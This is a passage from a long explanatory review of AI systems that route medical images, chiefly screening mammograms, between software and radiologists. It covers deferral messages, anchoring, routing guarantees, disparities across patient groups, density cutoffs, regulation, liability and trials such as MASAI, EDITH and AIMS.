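Participants did better when they saw the message and worse when they saw the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who read the message expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but the study did not record how long anyone took. Participants did not know that every photograph had been deferred, so photographs without a message may have seemed easy by comparison. If so, the benefit could shrink in a service where every case on a clinician's list carries the same message.

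Seeing the AI's prediction lowered participants' accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points because people and the AI found the same photographs difficult. When the AI was right, participants already agreed with it 70% of the time, and seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they already agreed only 45% of the time, so the prediction could mislead more of them, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points. The experiment deliberately used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but the AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At that rate, the same effects would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points on average.

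Bondi and colleagues doubt that the results would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the deferral message, but the combined effect of the message and the prediction was somewhat different for them.

In an experiment on acute respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who read a similar message left more patients untreated, especially if they had never used AI in practice. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so they are unlikely to have simply misunderstood the message.

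The form of the task may explain the difference. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI could defer on one condition while showing its predictions for the others. A clinician who saw "pneumonia likely" might have thought this explained the breathlessness and looked less hard for heart failure. This is my guess, which the experiment did not test. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the change.

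Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied effort in an online fact-checking experiment, again outside medicine. Participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. In that experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and to give people the rest and show them its prediction. Bondi and colleagues' results favour hiding the prediction on cases passed to people, so these experiments don't give hospitals a general rule about whether to show it.

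Under decision referral, radiologists see a "normal" label on some examinations and no label on others. They soon learn that a missing label means the AI classified the examination as uncertain or suspicious, so leaving off the label does not fully hide the AI's assessment.

### Reading before seeing the AI

If early advice anchors clinicians' judgement, they should do better by forming their own opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order matters. In their trial, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other gave their own first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

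Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The 3.0-percentage-point difference between the two orders had a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial had only enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points, so order may still matter. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

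That result is compatible with the worry about anchoring. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so an order that made physicians rely on it more should have raised their average score, even if they did worse on the cases the AI got wrong. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Having the physician answer first also did not guarantee two independent opinions, because the AI read the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. An image-reading AI avoids this problem if it never receives the radiologist's conclusion.

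In MASAI, radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's marks but after seeing its risk scores. Lång and colleagues mention the alternative of withholding all AI information until the consensus meeting to limit automation bias. ScreenTrustCAD did this but did not compare it with showing the AI's output earlier.

If a triage programme hid the scores, the first reader would read one mixed list, and the software would then send the examinations that scored 10 for a second reading. Cancer would be as common on the first reader's list as in ordinary screening. This would remove the bias that MASAI intended, at least for the first reader. We don't know which arrangement finds more cancers, but a trial could settle this without changing the number of readings.

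There is no such choice with automatic clearing, because readers know that the easiest examinations have been removed. The prevalence effect implies that they would miss fewer cancers and recall more healthy women among the remaining examinations. In the Córdoba trial, the AI strategy did lead to more detected cancers and more recalls, but the radiologists also had AI support, which could explain both increases.

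### A working day without easy cases

Radiologists reading screening examinations spend the vast majority of their time on normal ones, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026). Routing changes the mix of examinations they read. In MASAI's safety analysis, examinations that scored 10 made up 7% of the AI group's examinations but 13% of its initial readings, because each had two readers. Radiologists in that group therefore saw a detected cancer in about 10 of every 1,000 readings, twice as often as in the control group.

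Clearing or deferral changes the mix of cases much more. At the reading speeds in the German study, removing the examinations marked normal would cut the number read per hour from about 70 to 54, and each would take longer to read. Fewer readings might leave radiologists fresher, or a day without easy cases might tire them sooner. None of the routing studies described here measured fatigue, so both are conjecture. Either way, a capacity limit based on the number of cases would overload clinicians who receive only slow ones.

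Loss of skill is also conjecture here, since Everett and colleagues name it as a risk of over-reliance but did not measure it. A radiologist who sees few healthy breasts may lose her sense of how varied normal tissue is, and one who always reads with the software's marks may search less thoroughly when it fails. Trainees could be affected most. MASAI did not let newcomers read alone, so under its rule they would see only examinations that scored 10. A programme could give trainees a share of unsorted examinations and test experienced readers without AI every year or so.

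### What a routing rule can guarantee

The method of Gao and colleagues, which treats the display of advice as part of the routing rule, comes with a mathematical guarantee. A program predicts the loss from every available choice and picks the lowest. Gao and colleagues prove that such a rule does nearly as well as the best one in a set fixed beforehand, if the program's predictions are accurate enough on average. The shortfall in expected loss is at most

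2*ε* + log(*K*)/*τ*.

Here *ε* is the largest error in the predicted average loss, *K* is the number of choices, and *τ* controls how strongly the rule favours the choice that looks best. With *ε* = 0.01, *K* = 3 and *τ* = 200, the shortfall is at most about 0.026.

The proof has three steps. The learned rule's true loss exceeds its predicted loss by at most *ε*. Its predicted loss exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most log(*K*)/*τ*, because the learned rule favors choices with low predicted loss. The best rule's predicted loss exceeds its true loss by at most *ε*. The program therefore needs accurate predictions of average loss for the rules in the set and for the rule it ends up using, but not accurate predictions for each case or a correct psychological theory of the clinician.

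Suitable data are difficult to get because every choice, including every way of displaying the advice, must have had some minimum probability of being used in every kind of past case. In the researchers' bound, the number of cases needed to check the predictions grows with the inverse square of that probability, so a display used 5% of the time could need 100 times as many cases as one used half the time. A hospital that has always shown its radiologists the score has no usable data on hiding it, and would first have to vary the display at random.

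Gao and colleagues also tried a neural-network version on the Collab-CXR readings, choosing among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with advice. They trained it on 259 X-rays and tested it on 65. With no penalty for using a radiologist, it scored 0.795 on cloudy areas in the lungs, against 0.771 for always using a radiologist with advice (1 means perfect probabilities). On abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest, it scored 0.768 against 0.743, but the AI alone also scored 0.768, so always using the AI for these findings would have done as well. The test replayed stored readings. With only 65 X-rays, much of the gain on cloudy areas could be due to chance.

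The theorem lets a clinician's answer depend on the message she sees with a case, but it assumes that a new routing rule won't change her answer to the same case and message. The prevalence effect violates this assumption. If a new rule clears the easy examinations, cancer becomes more common among those she reads, and she may recall a woman she would have cleared before, given the same images and message.

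## Do routing errors fall more heavily on some patients?

A routing rule can miss far more disease in one group of patients than in another, and its overall results may not show this. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and lets an AI clear every examination that scores below a single cutoff. Cancer is equally common in groups A and B, but the AI was trained mostly on images of group A and gives lower scores to women in group B, whether or not they have cancer.

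| | Group A | Group B | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Women with cancer | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Examinations cleared | 63,000 (70%) | 8,500 (85%) | 71,500 (71.5%) |
| Cancers cleared | 11 (2%) | 12 (20%) | 23 (3.8%) |

Of all the women the AI clears, 99.97% do not have cancer. The figure for group B is still 99.86%, even though the rule clears one in five of the women in that group who have cancer. Group B is too small to affect the totals much.

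### Abstention can widen the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferral on confidence often works against group B, even though an AI ought to be unsure about patients unlike those it learned from. They used five datasets in which an AI can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so an AI can learn to look for tubes and other devices. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no device, some of whom are still undiagnosed.

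As the AI abstained more, its average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five datasets. But in the group where it had been least accurate, accuracy fell steadily on photographs of faces, and rose at some points and fell at others on X-rays, bird photographs and online comments. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

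Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the AI's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. If the AI abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it removes all cases with margins between −1 and 1. For bell-shaped margins, they prove that abstaining raises accuracy on a group's remaining cases if the AI is right on more than half of all the group's cases, and lowers it if the AI is right on fewer than half. The table applies their formula to three invented groups whose margins have a standard deviation of 1.

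| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share of cases the AI keeps | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention helps the second group, but the gap between the first and second groups grows from 24 to 27 points. In the third group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the uncertain ones makes the results worse.

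These results concern only the cases the AI keeps. In the table, the AI defers two-thirds of the cases in the weaker groups and about half in the strongest. If clinicians read the deferred cases well, the weaker groups could gain the most from the whole system, as older women did in part when CoDoC deferred more of their mammograms. Jones and colleagues did not measure what happens after deferral. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a system that shows people the AI's prediction only when the AI's confidence is high. Groups with little training data would then get less help from the AI, which is a loss wherever that help is good.

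Later imaging studies give mixed results. In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) trained a model to grade breast density on about 108,000 mammograms. When they excluded the most uncertain quarter of cases, agreement with radiologists rose from 0.65 to 0.68 (1 is perfect), but the average gap between racial groups grew from 0.041 to 0.059. With a different measure of uncertainty, the racial gap grew less, from 0.037 to 0.047, and the gap between types of X-ray machine shrank. Some of the groups were very small, and the study did not test cancer detection.

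Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the AI to reduce its error in whichever group has the highest error. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on the chest X-rays. The method requires group labels during training and may not work everywhere. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, tried it on photographs of skin lesions, and for some types of lesion the gap between younger and older patients widened slightly as the model abstained. Training on equal numbers from both age groups did worse. It narrowed the gap at first but lowered accuracy in both groups, and abstention then widened the gap, whereas abstention had narrowed it with the ordinary model. A hospital therefore has to check accuracy by group at the cutoff it will use.

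### Breast density

Breast density is the share of the breast that is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and hides tumours on a mammogram, so automatic clearing might harm women with dense breasts most.

In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran MASAI's version of Transpara on 99,489 Norwegian examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Clearing every examination scored 1 to 7 without human reading would have removed 70.8% of examinations from radiologists' workload and missed 21 of the 688 screen-detected cancers (3.1%). The researchers also simulated three rules with different cutoffs by density, and their counts show which density groups the missed cancers would be in.

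| Scores cleared | Examinations cleared | Fatty (81 cancers) | Some dense tissue (369) | Dense (200) | Extremely dense (38) | All (688) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 for everyone | 70.8% | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| 1–9 if extremely dense, 1–7 otherwise | 72.1% | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 23 |
| 1–9 in the two densest groups, 1–7 otherwise | 77.0% | 7 | 9 | 15 | 2 | 33 |
| 1–9 in the two densest groups, none otherwise | 26.6% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 17 |

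A single cutoff for everyone misses the largest share of cancers in women with fatty breasts, at 8.6% of their screen-detected cancers compared with 2.3% for all other women. Fatty breasts tend to get lower scores, as in the invented group B, with 32% scoring 1 compared with 18% of extremely dense breasts. A difference in missed cancers this large would arise by chance only about once in 100 comparisons, but it is based on only seven missed cancers. The cutoff misses none of the 38 cancers in extremely dense breasts, but that result is no more certain, since a true miss rate of up to 9% could also produce no misses in a group that small.

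Raising the cutoff for dense breasts saves radiologists time but misses more cancers in those women. The second rule clears 1,268 more examinations than the first and misses two more cancers, or one per 634 additional examinations. The third clears another 4,904 and misses ten more cancers, or one per 490. Both rates are much higher than the uniform rule's one missed cancer per 3,400 examinations cleared. In return, women with dense breasts would presumably get fewer needless recalls.

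The last rule causes no loss for women with less dense breasts, but it is worse than applying a lower cutoff to all women. Clearing every examination that scores 1 to 5 would remove 55.4% of examinations and miss 15 cancers.

Bergan and colleagues left interval cancers out of these scenarios. These cancers followed 4.1 per 1,000 examinations of extremely dense breasts and 0.4 per 1,000 of fatty breasts. As in the smaller Norwegian sample, clearing wouldn't add to them. But 12 of the 25 interval cancers in extremely dense breasts had a score of 10, so women with such breasts may benefit most from AI support. In contrast, a smaller 2026 review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, found a score of 10 less often in dense breasts (3 of 11 examinations) than in those with some dense tissue (13 of 30), though these numbers are too small to be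 conclusive.

### Age, ethnicity and type of cancer

Gommers and colleagues report that the higher sensitivity in MASAI's AI group was consistent across age and breast density. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. This 11-point gain is encouraging but imprecise. If a tenth of the cancers in each trial group were in extremely dense breasts, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to +32 percentage points.

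MASAI provides no evidence on ethnicity because the investigators did not collect that information, according to ecancer. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) provides some, from a British simulation using 306,839 stored examinations. The simulation routed cases by agreement instead of risk scores. If the AI agreed with the first radiologist, no second radiologist read the images; otherwise, the case went to ordinary double reading.

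| Cancers detected per 1,000 | Double reading | AI as second reader when it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Denser breasts | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| White women | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-White women | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The rule cut human reading by 42.5% and was noninferior in every group, with a margin of 5% of the detection rate. Many of the researchers worked for the companies behind the AI, but the study is large and the losses are similar across groups.

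The ethnicity result is weaker than it looks because it pools women from Black, Asian and mixed or other backgrounds. The rule missed about eight cancers among the 65,060 examinations of non-White women. About 19,300 of those examinations were of Black women, who would have had about 150 detected cancers at the pooled rate. If all eight missed cancers were in Black women, the rule would have missed about 5% of their detected cancers, and the pooled figure would be the same.

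The AI group in MASAI had fewer invasive lobular cancers, but neither the Norwegian data nor *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) suggests that triage would systematically send these cancers to the low-risk stream. In the Norwegian data, Transpara gave a score of 10 to 46 of 51 screen-detected lobular cancers (90%) and to 88% of the most common invasive type. Among interval cancers, it gave that score to 43% of lobular cancers and 44% of the most common type. In the 2026 study, the AI missed two of 15 lobular cancers, while at least one human first reader missed six.

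### Training a router to be fair

Madras and colleagues' early version of learning to defer could include a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, propose a more elaborate system called PecMan. It has a separate classifier for each patient group, such as men and women. A router chooses one or more classifiers, a clinician or a mixture, and a final network combines their answers. Training gives extra weight to difficult cases and to groups whose errors differ most from the average, and enforces a minimum share of work for the AI. PecMan requires each patient's group label during training but not afterwards.

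Zhang and colleagues tested it on four public datasets with simulated clinicians. They measured how well each system separated sick from healthy patients, averaged over every possible division of work between AI and clinicians. A second score subtracts a penalty for differences between groups. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for three of the datasets.

| | Mammograms, by age | Skin lesions, by sex | Chest X-rays, by race |
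|---|---|---|---|
| PecMan | 92.9 / 89.7 | 97.6 / 97.2 | 93.0 / 92.2 |
| Deferral with a fairness penalty | 92.0 / 88.6 | 94.0 / 93.6 | 91.0 / 90.8 |
| Deferral and combination, ignoring groups | 92.1 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 94.4 | 91.2 / 91.0 |

PecMan has the best scores throughout, so its fairness did not reduce its accuracy. But most of its advantage on the second score comes from higher overall accuracy. The difference between a system's two scores indicates how unequal its results are, and PecMan barely reduces that difference on mammograms. On chest X-rays, the difference is larger for PecMan (0.8 points) than for the other two systems (0.1 to 0.2), so the racial gap may have widened even if both groups did better.

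The simulated clinicians made errors at random, which probably makes PecMan look better than it is, as it did with Sun and colleagues' router. For mammograms, Zhang and colleagues assumed that clinicians were right for 92% of women up to 55 and 98% of older women, so they built some of the age gap into the test. A hospital also can't work out from PecMan's average scores how much clinician time PecMan would save at a given accuracy.

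The running costs are clearer. Zhang and colleagues note that a hospital would have to maintain, monitor and validate a model for each group. Their tests used one characteristic with two values. Covering every combination of five such characteristics would require 32 models, many trained on data from few patients.

### Should each group have its own cutoff?

A separate cutoff is a much simpler remedy. In the invented programme, lowering group B's cutoff until the AI cleared only 70% of that group would send radiologists 1,500 more examinations. If these contained eight of the 12 missed cancers, radiologists would find about one per 190 examinations, which would be a very good use of their time.

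This works because the same score means a higher risk in group B, and something similar may be true of breast density. At scores of 5 to 7, the Norwegian radiologists found six cancers in 4,179 examinations of fatty breasts, but only three in 19,730 examinations of all other breasts. A programme could therefore clear scores of 1 to 4 in fatty breasts and 1 to 7 in the rest. In these data, that rule would clear 66.6% of examinations and miss 15 cancers. The uniform cutoff of 5 misses the same number but clears only 55.4% of examinations. I would not adopt the rule on this evidence, because I chose the cutoffs after seeing the results and the whole advantage depends on six cancers.

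If a given score means the same cancer risk in every group, using separate cutoffs finds fewer cancers with the same number of readings. This is because separate cutoffs move radiologists' time from women who are more likely to have cancer to women who are less likely. A programme might still accept this to make miss rates equal, but other differences between groups would remain. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) distinguishes equal error rates from equal disease rates among people who get the same decision. In Norway, screening found 4.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations of fatty breasts and 8.4 per 1,000 of dense ones. A rule that cleared 70% of examinations and 2% of these cancers in each group would leave 0.11 cancers per 1,000 cleared examinations in fatty breasts and 0.24 in dense ones. The miss rates would be equal, but a normal result would be less reassuring for a woman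 with dense breasts.

Software can measure density from the images, but a programme has to ask about ethnicity, and the London centre in the British study had no record of it for 17% of examinations. Broad ethnic categories can also hide differences within them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises methods for abstaining fairly because researchers usually test them only on coarse groups. But finer groups have too few cancers to set a cutoff. Black women at the London centre would have had only about 150 cancers in five years, barely enough to show that fewer than 2% of them fall below the cutoff.

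Where the evidence is that thin, a programme could keep human readers for the group and let the AI clear only other patients' cases. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) gives a method for setting a different abstention rate for each group. It assumes that people will handle the deferred cases accurately and fairly, but human readers also miss more cancers in some patients than in others. Norwegian double reading found 81 of the 90 cancers in fatty breasts but only 38 of the 63 in extremely dense ones, so giving every dense examination two readers would not narrow that gap. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends offering women with extremely dense breasts an MRI scan every two to four years, which can reveal tumours that dense tissue hides on a mammogram.

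## Where is routing in use, and what do the rules allow?

Parts of Sweden and Denmark route mammograms by AI score in routine care. In the known examples, at least one radiologist still reads every examination.

Region Värmland in western Sweden has used AI since 2022 to select low-risk examinations for single reading, according to *AI frees up valuable time for radiologists in a Swedish healthcare region*, a customer story by Sectra, the region's software supplier. In slides from the Swedish breast cancer association, Sjödin (2025) lists six regions that planned to introduce AI-supported mammography: Skåne, Värmland, Halland, Jämtland, Västernorrland and Västerbotten. Sjödin also names Capio St. Göran, a Stockholm hospital that introduced it in 2023. Karin Dembrower, who led the ScreenTrustCAD trial, is head physician in breast radiology there, so the hospital may well use that trial's design,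 with AI as one of two readers, instead of MASAI's.

Several Swedish regions had adopted MASAI's model by January 2026, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial mejora la detección de cáncer de mama en Suecia* (2026). The article wrongly reports the trial's interval-cancer rates as detection rates, so I would not rely heavily on it alone.

Denmark's Capital Region uses the triage rule described earlier, in which one reader reviews cases with scores up to 7. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea depista mai devreme formele agresive de cancer* describes AI as partly in use in both countries.

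In Skåne, where MASAI took place, the region's advisory council concluded in *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024) that an AI and one radiologist may read screening mammograms together. The council gave this a priority of 6 on a scale where 1 is most urgent and 10 least, because it expected little or no medical difference. It also found that the AI would not save money in any scenario it examined, because a reading takes so little time that it costs little. If a radiologist costs 1,000 kronor an hour and reads 50 examinations in that time, dropping one reading saves 20 kronor, and the region has to pay for the AI out of that. The council supported the change because it could free scarce radiologists for other work.

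In a companion opinion with the same title, Region Skåne's council advised that only research studies should let an AI act as the only first reader and decide which images a radiologist sees. That arrangement would save money only if the AI cost less than 10 kronor per woman, well below current prices.

Swedish regions have had to make these decisions with little national help. The National Board of Health and Welfare's 2023 screening recommendation mentioned AI only as a possible future development. AI Sweden's *Responsible Use of AI in breast cancer screening* lists insufficient guidance from national agencies as one barrier to adoption. It also describes a project, planned to end in April 2026, to prototype such guidance.

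### What guideline bodies recommend

The European Commission's guideline panel suggests adding AI to double reading, but "suggests to not use single reading supported by artificial intelligence" in place of double reading. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. The panel decided on them in July 2023, according to the Commission's list of meetings, long before MASAI's full results. They still stood in July 2026.

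Neither recommendation quite fits MASAI's rule, which combines single and double reading. A programme that gave every woman two readers with AI support might achieve MASAI's gain in detection but would not reduce the number of readings. The AI recommendations do not cover examinations that no human reads.

The panel also suggests that each reader should read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, which could complicate triage. A radiologist who now reads 5,000 would read about 2,800 if her workload fell as much as it did in MASAI, so a programme would have to divide the reading among fewer people to keep each above the minimum.

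The European Society of Breast Imaging is more favourable. In its 2025 recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues write that AI in mammography screening "could be carefully recommended" and might at least partly replace one of two readers. They think the best way to use it is unknown and want programmes to monitor recalls, biopsies and detected cancers. They also regard all current products as optional aids to the radiologist, who may overrule them without giving a reason in the report. Under that view, a radiologist must still read every examination.

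Italy has gone further. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* describes a new guideline from ten scientific societies that suggests using AI to select which mammograms get one reader and which get two. The European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines* lists it as an Italian adaptation of the European recommendations. The guideline is not binding. Its supporters hope the time saved will let more regions invite women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, because many regions don't yet have the staff to screen these age groups.

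The Italian guideline also advises against replacing the second reader with AI. Most women would have one human reader under either triage or replacement, but suspicious examinations would be read by two people under triage and by one person and the AI under replacement.

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, has not recommended AI for routine breast screening. It has identified gaps in the evidence, and Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that a recent study helps address several of them.

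Some researchers think the evidence is already sufficient to give up human double reading when AI is in use. Alexander Katalinic, a PRAIM investigator, considers this justifiable based on PRAIM and MASAI, according to an article on AuntMinnieEurope branded by the mammography company Hologic. But every examination in PRAIM had two human readers, so of the two studies, only MASAI tested using one reader for most examinations.

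### Software that advises, sorts or decides

Regulators authorise medical software for a stated use. A hospital may therefore be allowed to show radiologists an AI's score but not to use that score to clear women.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate categories for software that advises doctors and software that sorts their cases. Software that marks and scores findings may inform a doctor's review of the images but not replace it. Software that orders a worklist may move a suspicious examination to the front, but under the FDA's definition, it may not remove any case from the queue. MASAI's triage does more than order a worklist because it also removes a second reader.

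In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Mammography is harder to automate this way because US federal rules require a written report on every examination that names the doctor who interpreted it. Even if the FDA authorised an AI to clear mammograms without a doctor, a screening centre could not use it that way unless those rules changed.

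The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no separate categories for these uses and assigns software to a risk class by how much harm a wrong decision could do. The manufacturer states the software's intended purpose, and an independent body has to certify most diagnostic software. ChestLink, the chest X-ray product, obtained a European certificate for autonomous reporting of normal images in 2022. Transpara has no such certificate. No regulator in the EU or the United States appears to have authorised any product in 2026 to clear screening mammograms on its own.

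The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight and, as Region Skåne's council points out, systematic follow-up of results. Human oversight does not necessarily require a person to read every image, so the Act alone does not settle whether a programme may leave some unread by a person.

#### Who answers for a missed cancer

When the AI only advises, the radiologist makes the decision, and she and her employer are responsible for it much as they would be without AI. But the software leaves a record, so if it marked a cancer and she dismissed the mark, a patient's lawyer could use that against her, even though the European Society of Breast Imaging does not ask radiologists to explain why they dismissed a mark.

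Ordering a worklist does not change who is responsible for the reading, but a patient could complain of a delay if the software put her examination at the back. With triage to single reading, the radiologist is responsible for her reading, and the programme is responsible for the decision to use only one reader.

If software clears an examination alone, a patient would have to bring her claim against the hospital that adopted the routing rule or the company that made the software. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. One missed cancer would hardly prove a defect, since every reader misses some.

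Blame matters less in Sweden, where patient insurance compensates people for avoidable injuries without proof of negligence. Liability is less settled elsewhere, and a specialist quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2026) says legal clarity is still needed.

### Countries with one reader

MASAI cut readings by 44% because two radiologists read each mammogram in traditional Swedish screening, according to Lund University. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each examination, so there is no second reading to remove. Including consensus meetings, there were 2,075 readings per 1,000 women in MASAI's control group and 1,155 in its AI group. An American centre that copied the AI group's procedure would therefore do about 15% more reading than it does now.

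In return, it could get most of the benefit of double reading with a small part of the extra reading work. The table below scales the earlier estimates of what second readings would find in MASAI to 100,000 women, leaving out consensus meetings.

| Who gets a second reader | Readings | Cancers added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100,000 | – |
| Women with a score of 10 | 107,200 | About 60 |
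| Women with scores of 8 to 10 | 123,200 | About 70 |
| Everyone | 200,000 | About 73 |

These numbers may not hold in the United States. American radiologists recall roughly one woman in ten, about five times the Swedish rate, so they probably already catch some of the cancers that only a second reader would catch in Sweden. For them, a second opinion might be more useful for avoiding needless recalls.

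A centre could also use scores to decide whose images to read first. The hospital that used Mirai to select its highest-risk patients did so to speed up their assessment. This changes how long women wait, but the same number of people read each mammogram.

A country with one reader per examination could save readings only by leaving some examinations unread. If it cleared 58% of them, it would save 58% of its readings, the same proportion as a country with two readers per examination. But the women whose examinations were cleared would lose their only reader, which US mammography rules do not permit.

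### Trials under way

Britain's EDITH trial compares two routing designs with ordinary double reading. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day is assigned at random to one of three groups:

1. Two people read every examination, without AI.
2. One person reads, and the AI acts as the second reader.
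3. The AI scores the examination first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the AI's result. Very high scores always go to arbitration.

Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that the investigators have tested four products. Towards the end of the study, they will run the products on stored images to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

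EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The investigators will regard one more detected cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. MASAI's AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers and 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 than its control group, so a similar result would meet both criteria. The EDITH investigators also plan to compare results by ethnicity, which was not possible in MASAI.

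Recruitment has begun in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The registry entry implies results on detection and recall in about 2029. Results on interval cancers will take longer, because Britain screens women every three years. If the last women join in November 2028 as planned, the interval cancer results cannot be complete before the end of 2031.

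EDITH's estimate should be much more precise than MASAI's. At MASAI's rate, each group of 220,000 women would have about 390 interval cancers. If both groups had the same number, the upper confidence limit for their ratio would be about 1.15, so EDITH could rule out a 20% increase without the AI group happening to have fewer interval cancers. Assigning whole clinic days at random makes the estimate slightly less precise.

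Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that the trial won't quickly fix the shortage of radiologists. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, about when the first results will arrive.

MASAI combined triage with AI assistance, and a trial under way in Norway comes closer to separating them. *AIMS Norway*, a page by the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI), describes two studies, both using Transpara. In AIMS 1, radiologists see the AI's results only at the consensus meeting, not during the initial reading. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, a copy of the registry entry, one radiologist reads mammograms scored 1 to 7, two read those scored 8 to 10, and those scored above 9.8 go automatically to consensus. The control group has independent double reading, which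 is a stricter comparison than MASAI's.

If AIMS 1 saves readings but finds no more cancers than its control group, that would support the view that the additional cancers found in MASAI came from the AI's assistance to radiologists. However, AIMS 1 does not fully separate routing from assistance, because the AI sends the highest-scoring cases to consensus by itself and the radiologists there see its results.

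AIMS 1 began in November 2024 and needs about 140,000 women, a number its investigators hoped to reach during 2026. The registry copy lists November 2026 for completing the main data collection, so first results could follow in 2027. The study runs until 2033.

In AIMS 2, radiologists can see the AI's results from the start, and medium-risk as well as low-risk examinations get a single reader. Its investigators planned to start in the first half of 2026 in Oslo and the neighbouring Vestre Viken district, with about 40,000 women, a small number for a screening trial. At Norway's usual detection rate, each group would have about 120 detected cancers, so the AI would have to raise detection by about 40% for the trial to have an 80% chance of showing a difference.

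In the United States, the PRISM trial, led by UCLA and UC Davis, will randomly assign hundreds of thousands of mammograms to be read by a radiologist alone or with AI support. It tests AI support for a single reader, so it will not show whether adding a second reader for high-scoring examinations is worthwhile.
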